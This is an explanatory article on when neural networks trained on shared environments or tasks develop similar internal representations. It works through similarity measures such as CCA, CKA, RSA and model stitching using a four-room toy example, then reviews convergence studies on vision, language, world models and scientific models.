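# How shared environments and shared tasks lead learning agents to similar internal representations, and when they do not

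## What it means for two agents to represent the world alike

Neural networks that learn from the same world, or for the same purpose, sometimes encode it in much the same way and sometimes perform equally well with quite different internals. When their representations grow more similar, researchers call it representational convergence. Representational alignment is their agreement at any one moment. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. The paper traces a version of the problem of comparing representations to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people experience colours differently.

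Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe two extreme views of how far networks converge. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internals that are incompatible with those of every other run. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks are roughly the same inside. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the stronger claim that increasingly capable models approach one shared representation of the world that produced their data. Evaluating such a claim requires knowing what "alike" means. The word has at least three meanings here, and two models can be alike in one sense but not in another.

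### Basic terms, in a flat with four rooms

A robot has to find the fridge in a flat with four rooms, two on the south side and two on the north. The agent is the neural network that steers the robot. It receives observations, chooses actions and is trained to do well by some measure. The flat is the environment, which produces the observations and responds to the actions. The state is the room the robot is in. The agent receives only an observation, here a camera image, and is not told the state directly. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action (north, south, east or west) given the observation. When the robot enters the northeast room, where the fridge is, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Every other step earns 0.

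The task here is to find the fridge. It could change to finding the sofa in the southwest room or predicting the next camera image, and the flat's walls, doors and views would stay the same. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) bases its experiments on this separation. The world is the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, and the tasks are seven geometric problems about those cities, such as finding the distance between two of them.

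Each image passes through the network's layers in sequence, and each unit in a layer outputs a number. The list of numbers that one image produces in a layer is its representation there. Writing the lists for N images as rows gives a table with N rows and one column per unit. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a representation as this table in their survey of similarity measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, and nearly everything below is a way of comparing two such tables. In the flat, one image per room is enough, so the table has four rows.

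Real experiments have much the same setup, with more rooms. Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, trained simulated agents to walk to a named object inside high-fidelity reconstructions of real apartments and offices. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Each move earned reward in proportion to how much closer it brought the agent to the object, and stopping earned more when the agent had a better view of the object. They compared the representations in the part of the network that processes the camera image, which contained about 80 per cent of the network's adjustable weights.

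Two families of methods train such agents. Both belong to reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error.

Value-based methods train a network to output a number Q for each observation and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, say 0.9. After every step the algorithm compares the old estimate Q(s, a) with one based on more information, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. In the flat, the estimate for going north from the southeast room climbs towards 1. The estimate for going east from the southwest room then climbs towards 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In this way, the reward at the fridge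 raises the estimates for rooms progressively further away. The policy follows directly from these estimates, since the agent takes the action with the highest one, apart from an occasional random action to explore.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The robot samples actions from its current policy π, and the algorithm records how much reward followed each one. It then moves the weights in the direction (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s), where R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline for the usual reward from that state, and the gradient term is the change of weights that makes action a more probable. This makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than usual and less likely if it earned less. Many of these agents also learn to predict the baseline, so the two families overlap. Wijmans and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular policy-gradient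 algorithm that restrains how far one update can move the policy.

Neither rule specifies what the hidden layers should represent. The error at the output flows back through the network and changes every weight, and the hidden layers end up with whatever representation happened to lower the error. So two robots that both walk straight to the fridge may encode the flat differently. Klabunde and colleagues note that networks in general can behave the same despite having dissimilar representations, but if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

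### Three senses of "alike"

Two agents may be alike in that the same information can be read out of both. For example, if a simple predictor can recover the robot's room from either network's activity, both networks carry information about the room. The predictor must be simple because an unrestricted one could recover the room from any code that gives different rooms different activity, however scrambled, and all such codes would then count as alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) rejects mutual information, which measures shared information in any form, for a related reason: in a network whose layers are all invertible, every pair of layers shares all information about the input.

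In a stricter sense, two agents represent the world alike if their representations have the same geometry, with the same pairs of states close together in space and the same pairs far apart. Two agents can differ in geometry even when the same information can be read from both. In Park's experiment, a linear predictor could recover city coordinates from the models trained on most of the single tasks, but the arrangements looked very different. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, training on angles produced a two-dimensional sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. Park also warns that the predictor finds only the directions one looks for, and that the models differed considerably in other directions.

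In the remaining, practical sense, two agents represent the world alike if one's network can use the other's representation. To test this, we can cut both robots' networks in half, feed the output of one's front half into the other's back half, and see whether the combined network still finds the fridge. This is a weaker requirement than matching geometry, because the back half may ignore much of what it receives. Unlike readability, it also requires the information to arrive in a form that an existing network can use with little or no translation.

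### Why comparing unit by unit fails

Suppose agent A has two units in the layer of interest and encodes the four rooms as southwest (0, 0), southeast (1, 0), northwest (0, 2) and northeast (1, 2). Its first unit separates east from west, and its second separates north from south. Agent B has the same code rotated by a quarter-turn and doubled, which gives (0, 0), (0, 2), (−4, 0) and (−4, 2) for the rooms in the same order. The correlation between A's first unit and B's first unit is exactly zero, even though both agents have the same map of the rooms.

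*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that, in general, hidden units in different networks have no natural correspondence. Which unit ends up tracking east depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. In this example, we could still compare the agents by matching each unit with its closest counterpart, since B's second unit tracks east. But if B's representation were rotated by 45 degrees, both of its units would mix both directions, and neither would match a single unit in A. The underlying reason, according to Wijmans and colleagues, is that one can apply any invertible linear transformation, with or without a shift, to a layer's activity and leave the network's output unchanged by applying the inverse to the next layer's weights.

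So a useful measure has to ignore some differences, and measures vary in which ones they ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list the transformations that are usually considered. Reordering the units is the mildest. Rotations and reflections include reordering as a special case and preserve all distances between points. Uniform scaling multiplies everything by one number. Invertible linear transformations can also stretch one direction more than another or shear the whole arrangement, which changes distances and angles. Shifts add the same constant to every point.

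There is little dispute about ignoring rotation and uniform scaling, but there is about ignoring stretching. The argument for ignoring it, as above, is that the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues disagree because training is sensitive to stretching, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its input varies most. They also observe that networks trained from different seeds tend to share their high-variance directions, so the amount of variation along each direction is information that a measure should keep. To see the effect of this choice, suppose a third agent, C, has A's code with the first axis stretched by four: (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2), (4, 2).

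### The measures

Let X be one agent's table and Y the other's, with the same inputs in the same rows and each column's mean subtracted. This centring removes shifts. A's rows become (±0.5, ±1) and C's become (±2, ±1). Below, ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

**Linear probes.** A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a chosen quantity Z, such as the robot's true position, out of a representation. Its score is the share of variance that the best linear fit explains:

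$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert Z - XW \rVert^2}{\lVert Z \rVert^2}$$

The fitted weights W can compensate for any invertible linear change to X, so a probe for position scores 1 on A, B and C. If the other agent's activity replaces Z, the formula compares the two networks directly, a method Kornblith and colleagues call linear regression. Stretching the representation used for prediction doesn't affect the score, but stretching the one being predicted can.

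**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA).** CCA looks for a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of the other agent's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It records that correlation, then looks for the next pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i} \operatorname{corr}(Xw_i, Yv_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i$$

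where p is the number of units in the narrower layer. For A and C the procedure weights C's first unit by a quarter, finds a perfect match, and does the same for the second axis. Both correlations are 1, and so is the mean. CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation.

Kornblith and colleagues prove a limitation of measures that ignore invertible linear transformations. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any such measure gives the same score to every representation of full rank (roughly, every representation without redundancy among its rows). If the robots had four units instead of two, almost any two codes for four rooms would get a perfect CCA score, including random ones. Plain CCA can also be sensitive to noise, because it counts a direction with little variance as heavily as one with a lot. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore discards the directions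 of least variance before applying CCA.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but takes a weighted mean:

$$\rho_{PW} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert \langle h_i, x_j \rangle \rvert$$

Here $h_i = Xw_i$ is the i-th weighted sum and $x_j$ is the activity of A's j-th unit, so a direction gets more weight when A's units express it strongly. Wijmans and colleagues use one minus this value as their distance between agents. The weights come from only one agent, so swapping the two can change the result. The weights also depend on the individual units, so Klabunde and colleagues classify PWCCA as a measure that does not ignore rotation, unlike CCA, from which it derives. In the four rooms, the weights make no difference because all the correlations are 1, and so is any weighted mean of them.

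**Representational similarity analysis (RSA).** This method comes from neuroscience and sidesteps the matching of units altogether. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs inside each system, which gives one list of distances per system, and then correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}\big(d_X(i,j),\, d_Y(i,j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

The differences RSA ignores depend on the distance measure used. With Euclidean distance, it ignores rotation, shifts and uniform scaling. A's six distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, √5 and √5, and B's are twice those in the same order, so the score is 1. In C, the rooms that were 1 apart in A are 4 apart, while those that were 2 apart are still 2 apart, and the correlation with A's distances drops to −0.16. Correlating the ranks instead of the distances, as the method's inventors did, gives 0.5 for the same pair.

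**Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** CKA also compares how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another, but through dot products in place of distances. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that the two methods become equivalent once RSA includes an extra centring step. In its linear form, CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert}$$

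and runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation and uniform scaling, so A and B score 1. For A and C, the table $Y^{\top}X$ has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives 32 on top. $X^{\top}X$ has 1 and 4, $Y^{\top}Y$ has 16 and 4, and the product of their sizes is √17 × √272 = 68. The score is 32/68, or 2/4.25, which is 0.47.

Kornblith and colleagues help explain the fall by showing that linear CKA behaves like CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it carries in both networks. The agents represent exactly the same directions, but the east–west direction carries a fifth of the variance in A and four fifths in C. The 2026 paper *Contravariance Theory* shows more generally that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can each lower raw linear CKA, even between networks that match exactly by the paper's own definition of alignment. CKA with an RBF kernel,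 a nonlinear similarity function, gives more weight to small distances, but it gave similar results to linear CKA in most of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments.

**Mutual nearest-neighbour score.** For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Y, and count the overlap. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathrm{mNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{Nk} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lvert \mathcal{N}^X_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^Y_k(i) \big\rvert$$

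Huh and colleagues rely on a score of this kind for most of their evidence. The score depends only on which items are nearest neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) observes that any transformation that preserves the neighbour sets therefore leaves the score unchanged, even if it badly distorts the large-scale layout. With Euclidean distance and k = 1, A and B score 1. The southwest room's nearest neighbour is the southeast room in A, one unit away, but the northwest room in C. The same switch happens for all four rooms, so A and C score 0. Unrelated codes would agree about one time in three here, which is why such scores need a correction for chance. The choice of distance matters here too. Many papers use cosine distance, which compares directions from the origin and so is undefined for the southwest room at (0, 0).

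The points in C's code form the same rectangle as A's, twice as long as it is wide, but with the southeast and northwest rooms swapped. A and C would therefore be identical under a measure that ignored which point belonged to which room. This is why every method above needs the same inputs in the same rows, and why Huh and colleagues have to use images paired with their captions to compare a vision model with a language model.

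**Stitching.** Take the first ℓ layers of agent B and the layers after ℓ of agent A, join them with a small trainable layer s, and train only s. The stitching penalty is the loss of the hybrid minus the loss of the original A:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s \in S} \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

Bansal and colleagues point out that without s, the test would fail even for two networks that are identical apart from the order of their units. The set S of permitted joining layers determines which differences the test ignores, such as reordering if S contains only reorderings, or rotation if it contains rotations. S usually contains linear layers. One of these can divide C's first axis by four, which gives A's back half exactly the code it was trained on, so the penalty is zero.

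The joining layer could make stitching succeed even when the two networks represent the world differently. To guard against this, Bansal and colleagues keep the layer very simple and, as a control, stitch an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty is then high, especially at later layers, so the joining layer cannot turn an untrained network's output into a good representation.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores unequal stretching | A and B | A and C |
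|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for position | yes | yes | yes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| CCA (mean) | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | no | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| RSA (Euclidean, plain correlation) | yes | yes | no | 1 | −0.16 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.47 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1, Euclidean) | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Stitching with a linear layer | yes | yes | yes | no penalty | no penalty |

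A and C are completely alike in what information can be read from their representations and in how they use it. Their geometry is somewhere between half alike and not alike at all. Each of these answers is valid, but a paper that reports only one of them could support either the conclusion that A and C are alike or the conclusion that they are not, depending on which one it reports.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check to help settle which measure is best. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different seeds and tested whether each layer in one copy was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression, 11.1 per cent for PWCCA and 1.4 per cent for plain mean CCA. With Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, however,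 all the measures did reasonably well. The check also assumes that layers at the same depth *should* be the most alike, which is plausible for copies of one design, and it does little to show what a middling score means.

Bansal and colleagues report that networks differing only in their random seed can have CKA scores as low as 0 in some settings, even though stitching them together adds at most 3 percentage points of error. They also imagine adding a thousand random, useless units to a layer, which would lower CKA but not affect stitching, because the joining layer would discard them. The stitching penalty is measured in units that people care about (error here, lost reward for a robot), whereas it is hard to say what separates a CKA of 0.9 from one of 0.8. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise finds that CKA can differ greatly from the similarity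 that stitching reveals.

This is a good argument for using stitching to test whether one network can use another's representations. It seems weaker as an argument against CKA, which measures geometric similarity that stitching with a linear layer cannot measure. Stitching results also depend on the back half's task, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that stitching works best between networks of similar architecture.

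### Three situations to keep apart

All these measures compare two trained networks and return a number. The conclusions we can draw from that number about why the networks are similar or different depend on how they were built and trained.

The simplest case is agents trained separately on the same task, such as two robots that each learn to find the fridge in the same flat. If the robots differ only in their random seeds, the similarity between their representations shows how tightly the flat, task and learning method together constrain what they learn, but not which of the three is responsible. Agents trained on the same task can also differ in other ways, such as architecture. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on each of three tasks, and their representations clustered by architecture under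 both SVCCA and CKA.

Agents may also train separately on different tasks in the same environment, such as one robot learning to find the fridge and another the sofa. A raw score comparing them is close to useless without a baseline, because even two robots trained to find the fridge differ from each other. Wijmans and colleagues therefore split the target objects into two halves and train several agents on each half. They compare the average distance between agents from different halves with the average distance between agents from the same half, and count only the amount by which the first exceeds the second as an effect of the task.

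When agents train together, their representations may also become alike because of their practice with each other. Suppose two robots share the flat and earn a reward only when they end up in the same room. Each robot's movements change what the other sees and which of its actions earn a reward. If their representations come out alike, the cause may be the flat, the task, or the months of practice with that particular partner, and comparing the two robots with each other cannot separate these causes. One would need to compare them with a robot from another training run that had a different partner in the same flat.

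## The view that a shared world produces shared representations

On one view, trained networks develop similar representations mainly because they learn from the same world. For example, two robots that learn separately in the same flat both have to capture its layout to perform well, so their networks should encode the same thing once they perform well enough. Phillip Isola, senior author of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, makes this case for image and language models in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), where he calls them "both shadows of the same world". The phrase alludes to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the objects outside only by the shadows they cast. Strictly, the shadows are the training data, and the models have to infer the world from them.

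### The first convergent-learning experiments

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier from different random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies were almost equally accurate, with first guesses correct for 58.65 to 58.84 per cent of images. For each unit in one copy, the researchers found the unit in another copy whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, 17 per cent of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent over the next three layers and fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

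Some of the mismatch arose because the copies divided the same information differently among their units. When a weighted sum of units in one copy was used to predict a single unit in the other, a few units accounted for most of the prediction in the first two layers (an average of 4.7 in the first and 2.5 in the second). Li, Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the copies learn the same small subspaces but use different axes within them. From the third layer on, even sums over all the units predicted poorly, and the researchers did not know why.

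All four copies were trained on the same photographs and labels and had the same architecture, so any of these could have produced the part that recurred. According to Quanta Magazine, strong models trained on one dataset may agree only because they have all picked up its quirks, so agreement between models trained on different datasets would be better evidence that the world behind the data is the cause. Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, would be more convincing still.

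### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its three causes

Huh and colleagues looked for this stronger evidence. They compared 78 vision models with varied architectures, learning objectives and training data, and found that models that solved more of 19 standard image-classification tasks also had more similar representations. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and compared each image's ten nearest neighbours with its caption's. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the score for this overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement, and critics have since questioned the statistics behind the trend, as a later section describes.

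Huh and colleagues propose three causes, the first of which is task generality. Every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for few. A robot that only has to recognise the fridge's room can use a code that doesn't distinguish between the other three rooms, but that code fails once the robot must also find the sofa. Huh and colleagues think large datasets narrow the options in the same way, and they regard predicting the next word as a great many tasks in one. Park tests this cause directly, and the results are covered in the discussion of tasks.

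The second cause is model capacity. If one representation is the best possible for a given learning objective, small networks may be unable to express it, and two of them can learn different approximations. Large networks, even with different architectures, are more likely to be able to express it, and if training finds it, their representations will match.

Capacity can also work against agreement, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues answer this with their third cause, a preference for simplicity. They argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits even when they could fit the data in more complicated ways, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. The preference comes partly from explicit penalties, such as those on large weights, and partly from the training process itself.

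Only the first of these causes involves the world. Capacity and simplicity are properties of the learner, and they would make networks' representations converge just as much on data from an invented puzzle. The hypothesis is "Platonic" because it also claims that a single structure, the statistics of the real world, is useful for nearly every task. As a claim about environments, this is weaker than it may sound, because Huh and colleagues say that their argument holds only for systems trained to do well at many tasks. They say a special-purpose system may find shortcuts with little relation to reality, so they make no prediction about, for example, two robots that only look for a fridge.

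One of their own results also supports this. CLIP, a family of vision models trained on images paired with text, aligned unusually well with language models, but less so after further training to sort images into ImageNet's categories. The images still showed the same world, but the task had become narrower and the training data had also changed.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the similarity between models may come from researchers' shared choices rather than from the world. Researchers often set out to build systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware.

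### The co-occurrence argument

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one appearance in each kind of data, and no two events share an appearance. In the flat, an event is the robot being in a particular room. One learner receives a camera image of the room, and the other the room's name.

Let the robot wander about while the door between the south and north sides is usually shut. Now note which rooms it occupies at pairs of nearby moments. Suppose 160 such pairs come out as follows, with every pair counted in both orders:

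| | Southwest | Southeast | Northwest | Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Southeast | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Northwest | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Northeast | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Each room accounts for a quarter of the entries. If nearby moments had nothing to do with each other, every cell would therefore contain 160 × ¼ × ¼ = 10. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the actual frequency with this chance level:

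$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is log 2 = 1 for a room with itself, log 1 = 0 for two rooms on the same side, and log ½ = −1 for rooms on opposite sides.

A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell pairs of observations from nearby moments (positive pairs) from pairs drawn independently (negative pairs). Its score for a pair is the dot product of the two representations. The training loss is lowest when this score equals the log odds that the pair is positive. By Bayes' rule, these log odds are

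$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b) + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the share of positive pairs in training. If training uses two positive pairs for every negative one, the added constant is log 2 = 1. The ideal dot products are then 2 for a room with itself, 1 for its neighbour on the same side and 0 for rooms on the other side.

A layer with six units can produce exactly these numbers if it represents the southwest room as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the southeast as (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the northwest as (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and the northeast as (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The first unit is active in both south rooms, the fourth is active in both north rooms, and each of the other four is active in only one room. The division into north and south comes from how rarely the robot passed through the door, and no one told the learner about it.

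The second learner receives names instead of images. Each name goes with exactly one image, so its co-occurrence table contains the same sixteen numbers under different labels, and its ideal dot products are also 2, 1 and 0. Its code may be a rotated version of the first learner's, but the geometry is identical. Linear CKA between the two is therefore 1, even though neither learner has received any of the other's data.

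An exact solution does not always exist. With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the constant is 0 and the dot products would have to be 1, 0 and −1, which add up to −4 over the whole table. But the dot products must add up to the squared length of the sum of the four codes, which can't be negative, so no set of codes fits. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists if the world is smooth enough. Roughly, each event must recur near itself far more often than chance, and the PMI values for different events must lie close together. They concede that this condition is somewhat strict, but do not think convergence depends on an exact fit.

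They also tried the idea on real data. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, computed the PMI, and used it to arrange the colours in space. Separately, they arranged 20 colour words by their distances in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive differences between colours. This illustrates the idea well, but the comparison relies on judging the layouts by eye, and colour is a favourable case because it is common in both photographs and everyday language.

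### What fails without each assumption

The argument requires observations that lose no information. Suppose the second learner receives only the words "south side" or "north side". It cannot distinguish southwest from southeast, so it gives both the same code. Two south-side observations co-occur 60 times, compared with 40 expected by chance, so their PMI is log 1.5 = 0.58, while the PMI for opposite sides is still −1. Linear CKA with the image learner falls from 1 to 0.90. Although 0.90 is still high, no probe could recover the room from the second learner's code.

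Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot fully converge if their data contain different information, and suggest that the information the data share limits how closely the models can align. In a preliminary test, they shortened detailed image captions to various lengths and found that longer captions gave better alignment with vision models. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks the main experiment favored the hypothesis too much. He points out in Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what we encounter is hard to translate, which is why people visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. The caption test seems to support both sides, since alignment improves as the information comes to match, but the information in most data doesn't match.

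The learners also need to see the same events in the same proportions. If one learner's data came from a week when the door stood open, southwest might co-occur about equally often with each of the other three rooms. The best code would then have no division into sides. This learner's geometry would differ from the earlier one's, even though both learned from the same flat and both were correct about their own data.

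The proof also assumes that the learners are contrastive and have enough data, capacity and training to reach the optimum. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that learners that predict missing or future data behave similarly. Reward-trained agents differ because their training does not require their hidden layers to match a table of co-occurrences. There is formal work on other kinds of models, including *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), and the next section covers what researchers have proved.

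Agents raise another difficulty because their actions determine what they observe, whereas events in the idealised world arrive in the same way whatever the learner does. A robot that often fetches things from the fridge keeps moving between the southeast and northeast rooms, so those rooms co-occur often. A robot that works around the sofa produces a different co-occurrence table. Co-occurrence depends on both the flat and the robot's policy, so there is no reason to expect agents with different habits to have the same table.

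A world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions, avoids part of this problem. It usually predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. The result of an action depends on the environment, not on why the agent chose it. So two agents with different habits could learn the same rules for how actions change the environment, if both try enough of the same actions.

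### A test on world models

Some evidence suggests that differently built world models contain the same information. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the video games Breakout and Pong. Approximately linear probes could read the state of the game from both, and interventions on the representations confirmed that the models use them. The two models are therefore similar in what can be read from them, but it remains open whether their representations share the same geometry.

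*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined both geometry and interchangeability, using a design called the DINO World Model. A frozen vision network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a set of features. A six-layer transformer, the predictor, learns to predict the next image's features from recent features and actions. To reach a goal, a planner tries out action sequences in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image.

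The experiment kept the predictor's design fixed and varied the encoder among four types. DINOv2, used in four sizes, learned from images without labels. SigLIP learned to match images with text, and MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. These three are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The fourth, ResNet, is an older convolutional network. The five simulated environments were two navigation tasks (PointMaze and Wall), a pushing task (PushT), and two manipulation tasks, one with a rope and one with granular material.

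Li, Ma and colleagues trained a predictor on the smallest DINOv2 for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and used it as a fixed reference. They measured how many nearest neighbours the other predictors shared with it during training. Predictors trained on larger versions of DINOv2 were close to the reference from early on, while those trained on SigLIP and MAE started further away and moved closer in most environments. The ResNet predictor's overlap with the reference stayed near a low baseline.

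To check whether the predictors were only passing on a similarity that the encoders already had, the researchers compared the raw encoder features with the predictors' internal states after one epoch and after ten. The encoders were already somewhat alike. After one epoch, the predictors were usually less similar to each other than their encoders were, but by the tenth their similarity had often risen again, especially for the vision transformers. Over the same period, the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders. In the rope and granular environments, several became less like them even as similarity between predictors increased.

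This makes simple inheritance an unlikely explanation for the rise, but the shared world may not explain it either. A recovery from the low reached after one epoch is weaker evidence than a rise above the encoders' starting level. The predictors also had the same architecture and learned in the same environment, so their shared architecture could account for some of the agreement. A useful control would be to train predictors on the same images but with different rules for how the images change. If these predictors became just as similar, the environment's dynamics would not be the cause.

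Results from longer training give the hypothesis only limited support. At epochs 20, 30 and 50, similarity to the reference sometimes rose slightly, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off. The order of similarity stayed broadly the same, and ResNet was still the least similar in Wall and the two manipulation environments. Any pressure towards agreement from the prediction objective therefore doesn't keep increasing with training time.

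ResNet's separation is the clearest sign that a shared world is not enough to produce shared representations. Poor performance alone does not seem to explain it. Planning with ResNet succeeded in only 30 per cent of attempts in Wall, against 90 per cent for the reference model. In PointMaze, however, it succeeded in 76 per cent, slightly more than the 72 to 74 per cent for the three larger DINOv2 models, whose representations were much closer to the reference model's. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that architecture strongly constrains convergence, though they note that a two-dimensional map of ResNet's PointMaze representations shows a visible trend towards the transformers' pattern.

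The results may also depend on the choice of reference. If two predictors each share four of ten neighbours with the reference, with no overlap between the two sets, both have moved towards the reference without sharing any of those neighbours with each other. Li, Ma and colleagues chose DINOv2 as the reference for its overall planning performance, but MAE did better in the granular environment, ending 0.30 from the goal compared with 0.50 for DINOv2. When they repeated the comparison with SigLIP and MAE as references, the scores and some rankings changed. The vision transformers were still more similar to one another than to ResNet, so this division does not depend on using DINOv2 as the reference, though finer rankings might.

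They also stitched pairs of predictors together and used the hybrids for planning. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

| Early layers from | Later layers from | Joined after layer | Success in Wall | Success in PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 1 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 2 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 3 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
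| DINOv2 | MAE | 3 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 3 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

Before stitching, DINOv2 and SigLIP both scored 1.00 in PointMaze, and their hybrids scored 0.10 to 0.24 lower. In Wall they scored 0.90 and 0.86, and the best hybrids lost about a quarter of that success rate. Li, Ma and colleagues describe the losses with a "retention score", which divides the hybrid's success rate by the product of the two original rates. This inflates the scores of hybrids made from weak planners. If two models each succeed half the time, a hybrid that succeeds a quarter of the time gets a perfect score.

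The hybrids with MAE's early layers failed almost completely in Wall. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning there, reporting its success rate as 0.56 in one place and 0.66 in another. But MAE achieved that rate with the same early layers followed by its own later ones, so the early layers must contain enough information to succeed in more than half of the attempts. The hybrids failed to translate that information into a form that DINOv2's or SigLIP's later layers could use, which looks like incompatibility between two working models of the same environment.

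The successes are harder to interpret because the trained adapters are more powerful than the simple joining layer that Bansal and colleagues used. A two-layer nonlinear network translated between the halves, and another translated the final output. Such adapters can do some of the computation themselves, and none of the eight hybrids had an untrained front half, which would have shown how much. The near-zero results in Wall show that the adapters cannot make every hybrid work, but there is no such evidence from PointMaze, where every hybrid reached at least 0.72.

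### Models of matter

Scientific models are useful for studying convergence because the world they share is unusually well defined. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read text strings that encode a molecule's structure, and others read the three-dimensional positions of atoms. Agreement between these two kinds of model exceeded the highest values reported between language and vision models, as measured by a version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) restricted to nearest neighbours. Among materials models, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best-performing model.

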